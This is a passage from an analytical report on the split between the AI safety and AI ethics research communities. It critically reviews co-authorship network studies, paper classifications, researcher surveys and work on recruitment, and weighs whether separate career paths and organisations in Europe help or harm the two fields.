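However, some of that gap comes from the method, because the same papers supply both the links and the labels. Suppose two researchers publish only two papers, both written together and both on adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model). Both researchers get the safety label, and their link counts as staying inside the group even if they would gladly work with an ethicist. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never share a paper in this dataset, because the paper's keywords would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among the authors 1,000 times to show that the result wasn't due to chance, but shuffling doesn't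 remove this circularity.

Mixed authors are also common, making up 2,328 of the 4,564 (51%), although a single keyword from the other list is enough to count an author as mixed.

### How much depends on a few bridge authors

Bridge authors are researchers whose joint papers connect two groups that otherwise have few links. Roytburg and Miller say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but in their detailed results they rank authors rather than papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors and 58.0% through the top 1%.

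Nearly all of this concentration comes from the network's general shape, in which a few prolific people connect almost everybody. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, 86.4% of the chains still ran through the top 5%. Very little of the concentration is specific to the gap between safety and ethics, so it is weak evidence that a handful of brokers hold the two fields together.

They also removed the best-connected authors to see what happened:

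| Authors removed | Links inside a group | Chains through the top 5% | Chains through the top 5%, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

Roytburg and Miller treat the fall in the third column as a sign of extreme fragility, but the fall is just as steep with shuffled labels. The rise in homophily is better evidence. After they removed 400 authors, fewer than one in ten, homophily reached 90.7%, so the share of links that cross between the fields had dropped from 17% to 9%. The people with the most co-authors seem to supply many of these links.

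The separation seems more modest by another of their measures. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random.

The paper gives two accounts of what caused the divide. Early on, Roytburg and Miller trace it to arguments. Ethics researchers think focusing on extreme risks distracts from present harms, and safety researchers find calls for justice hard to turn into engineering. In the conclusion, they suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields' subjects overlap so much. Either account could be right, since their data show who worked together but not what anyone believed before choosing a field.

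### Four ways of handling the tension

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers say about the other field, which counts of joint papers leave out. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and researchers, including preprints.

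They had a language model give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One measures how directly it engages with the other field, and the other how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or more counts as high, which produces four categories:

| Category | Engagement | Combination | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
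| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's way of seeing the problem. Safety papers were more likely to mention the other field's concerns, though often without discussing its arguments. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

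Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their scores can't show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper on whether a loan algorithm treats women fairly would count as disengaged, even though it has no particular reason to mention loss of control over AI. The 95% figure is better read as a measure of specialisation than of hostility. The smaller categories also rest on difficult judgements. When the researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was only moderate until they had read its explanations and revised some of their own scores.

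They found more common ground in the problems the two fields study. Researchers in both worry about models that nobody can explain, benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, poor information about training data, systems that fail when conditions change, malicious use and weak governance. But the two groups often approach the same problem differently. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants to understand a model's internal workings well enough to monitor and control it.

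Some problems need both kinds of expertise. Methods that make a language model produce less toxic speech can also bias it against marginalised groups. If separate teams tested for toxicity and bias, the first would record an improvement and the second might not know what had caused the damage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest systematic research into how the two fields' safeguards interfere with each other and who is harmed as a result.

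The few papers that bridge the fields, 59 in all, are mostly about values. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None deals with robustness against attack, compared with one in five disengaged papers. This fits the explanation based on subject matter, because researchers seem to engage with the other field when their questions overlap, but not when the work is purely technical.

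Academic papers can be a poor guide to policy organisations, though. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields discussed public oversight, such as auditing and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did. In London, by contrast, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CLTR have both recommended incident reporting.

### What researchers report about their own training

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together. Of the survey respondents, 44% lived in Europe and 71% worked in universities. They included 32 technical researchers, 26 people who study AI in its social setting, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy and related subjects.

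The study is about research that collects data from people, for example through interviews, surveys or experiments. All the groups valued such research more than their current practice would suggest. Technical researchers valued it less than social researchers did, and they collaborated across disciplines less than either social or governance researchers did.

The participants disagreed much more about methods than about danger. Researchers from different disciplines gave similar ratings of how serious four risks were, including human extinction and biased decisions. The only clear difference was that governance researchers expected the harms sooner. If people chose their field because of fixed beliefs about which risks matter, these ratings would probably differ more. But people who attend a joint conference are probably less divided than colleagues who stay away.

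The survey only weakly supports the idea that career pressure keeps the fields apart. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated lack of time the largest barrier to research with people, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Effects on publication and careers scored about 1. Cost may explain part of this. One interviewee put the computing cost of a typical paper at under $1,000, and another had to abandon an experiment with human participants that would have cost $300,000.

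The interviews still show how training can narrow a junior researcher's choices. One student's mentors opposed working with human subjects. Another planned to fit social questions into a doctorate that would still look like ordinary AI research to an adviser interested only in benchmarks. A third, a woman in a theoretical group, avoided human-subject studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as women's work. Self-selection alone can't explain these cases, because a supervisor or research group was pushing against what each student wanted to study. These are only a few cases, however, and Bo and colleagues note that people who volunteered for an interview probably already favoured this kind of research.

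### What these studies can't show about jobs in Europe

A co-authorship network is an unreliable record of staff movement. It would link Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, for instance, although neither changed jobs to write their joint papers. If a researcher left the institute for AISI and stopped publishing, they would drop out of the network just as they made an indirect move.

Conference authors aren't think-tank staff either, and work such as CLTR's advice to the Cabinet Office or AlgorithmWatch's complaint about Google would not appear in conference proceedings. The "safety" papers also cover much more than frontier risk, including work on how image classifiers and other ordinary systems cope with unfamiliar data. Someone who writes such papers may have no view on whether AI threatens humanity.

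None of the headline figures is specific to Europe. Bo and colleagues surveyed about 41 people in Europe, most of them probably academics. The interviewee closest to this report's subject was a manager at a European non-profit, who thought the studies needed for AI policy did not yet exist.

Policy staff could be more or less divided than academics. Those on both sides deal with the same officials and laws, which gives them reasons to meet. But a think tank has only a few posts to fill and can choose people it already knows, whereas a conference paper can have ten authors from ten institutions.

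### Does recruitment shape belief?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed argument that separate career paths deepen the split. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. It argues that each helps spread the same ideas and gives members a reason to stay.

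An imaginary computer science student in the United States, interested in the ethics of technology, illustrates how a career path could shape someone's beliefs. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about humanity's future and decides to work on risks from AI. Later, at a technology company, the student keeps up with safety papers on the community's forums. A student with the same initial concern could have gone into AI ethics. If the difference came from which group each student happened to find first, then the path shaped their beliefs.

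Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that recruits came mainly from computing, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and tended to read the same few books. She said the career organisation 80,000 Hours directed them towards problems that were important, solvable and neglected. It presented extreme risk from AI as neglected because, in its view, everyone else was working on ethics. A newcomer could therefore come to see AI ethics as a crowded field before meeting anyone who worked in it.

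Friendship and convenience add to the effect. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the researcher Alex Altair says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. The same article reports that David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked non-academic safety researchers why they didn't publish in ordinary academic venues. One reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Outsiders would find it harder to get a job in this circle, and its members would hear fewer objections from strangers.

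Some people inside the community share the concern. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that recruiters have more incentive to get people to contribute than to check whether their own arguments are sound. Many recruiters aren't experts in machine learning or AI safety.

Ahmed's own interviews complicate the argument, because joining evidently didn't bring everyone to the same beliefs. She found most people earnest, but not all of them believed in longtermism or considered themselves effective altruists. Some wore the movement's merchandise while saying they just liked the community. The study also looks at only one side. AI ethics has its own reading lists, conferences and funders, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that hardly anyone has studied them in the same way. Ahmed has worked at the AI Now Institute, on the harms-focused side, which doesn't make her findings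 wrong but is another reason to want a matching study of AI ethics.

Defenders of these programmes answer that the programmes exist to bring capable people to a neglected problem. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written from a funder's perspective, cites a 2023 survey in which people listed the four most important influences on their careers. Unprompted, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the funder supported. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also argues that a good university group can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field.

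Both sides can use the 60% figure. It suggests that recruitment changes careers, as Ahmed and colleagues maintain, but the question was about careers, not beliefs. Some people may already have feared catastrophe before they were recruited. Defenders can also point out that learning from a good argument isn't indoctrination, and that medical and law schools change their students' views too. A course could easily cover the best objections, including those from AI ethics, and the fair test is whether students meet them.

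Selection must also have a strong effect on graduates' views. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. With so many applicants, the programme can choose people who are already committed. Its graduates would then hold strong views about AI risk even if the training had no effect on them.

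The obstacles may also have little to do with ethics. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals from fields such as technology, policy and law, with an average of 15 years' experience. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. If experienced people from other fields also find AI safety hard to enter, the absence of people from AlgorithmWatch doesn't prove that employers object to their views.

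Money is also part of the explanation, but the clearest natural experiment is hard to interpret. The FTX Future Fund paid for many AI safety projects in 2022, then dissolved when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community remained strong afterwards. Either shared beliefs and friendships held it together or other donors replaced the lost funding. Transformer reports that one of those donors, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024.

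### The case for keeping the paths separate

Specialists are useful because skills such as tracing the internal workings of a language model or running a good citizens' jury usually take years to learn. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more cooperation but argue that separate communities can pursue independent lines of research that a forced merger would weaken. If one field is wrong about which risks matter, researchers in the other may notice.

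Separate careers also protect independence. If policy staff moved between AlgorithmWatch, AISI and CLTR every two years, they would have a reason not to offend a future employer. The AI safety field already has this problem with AI companies. Transformer describes evaluators, funders and company researchers who share offices, are friends and are sometimes married to each other, and finds that these ties create at least the appearance of conflicts of interest.

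The worry about absorption is more political. AI ethics organisations fear that they would have to cooperate on the terms of whoever has more money. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that even at a conference meant for both fields, "the safety groups have money and presence". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that organisations can adopt the other side's language as cover without changing their priorities. Bo and colleagues describe a related risk, "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to a study to make it look more rigorous. If frontier-risk organisations generally pay more, as the London advertisements suggest, making it easier to change jobs might also mostly move staff away from the harms-focused side.

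These are good reasons for having separate organisations, but weaker reasons for keeping junior staff apart. A researcher from AlgorithmWatch could spend six months at SaferAI while both organisations kept their own funders, boards and opinions. The researcher would return knowing how frontier-risk staff judge evidence, and could criticise them more accurately. Separation is also a disadvantage when a problem does not belong clearly to either field, as with toxicity filters that make a model more biased.

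The fear of absorption is harder to answer, because the host organisation can end up recruiting the person on secondment. A fair exchange would probably need to guarantee staff a job to return to and equal pay during the placement, which a small charity might need a funder to provide.

### Whether there are two camps at all

Bristow and colleagues would object to this question's framing because they reject the picture of two camps. People who believe the usual stereotypes of each side may keep quiet when they agree with the other side, because they think nobody else in their own community does. Outsiders would then see two united groups despite many private doubts.

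The network studies can't settle this objection because they began by sorting papers into safety and ethics, so they could only find two groups or a mixture of the two. Some of their results still support Bristow and colleagues, including the 51% of repeat authors whose papers use keywords from both lists. The people Bo and colleagues surveyed also agreed closely about the seriousness of risks, which supports the same view.

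The boundary also depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it appealing but at odds with how many people in AI safety talk about their field. Under this definition, much of the Ada Lovelace Institute's work would be AI safety, and a researcher who moved from there to CLTR would have changed employer without changing field.

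If a funder thinks AI ethics and frontier risk are two camps, it will pay for two sets of fellowships, and a graduate will have to choose one. Employers will then treat that choice as a sign of what the graduate believes. The labels could separate people in this way even if they described hardly anyone's opinions accurately at first.

Bristow and colleagues suggest remedies including joint projects between the two communities and, where possible, empirical tests of disputed claims. They also propose institutions with a separate team for each concern, so that colleagues can disagree about priorities without working for rival organisations. AISI has come closest to this in Europe, but its neglect of bias shows that an institution covering many subjects must still decide which to leave out.
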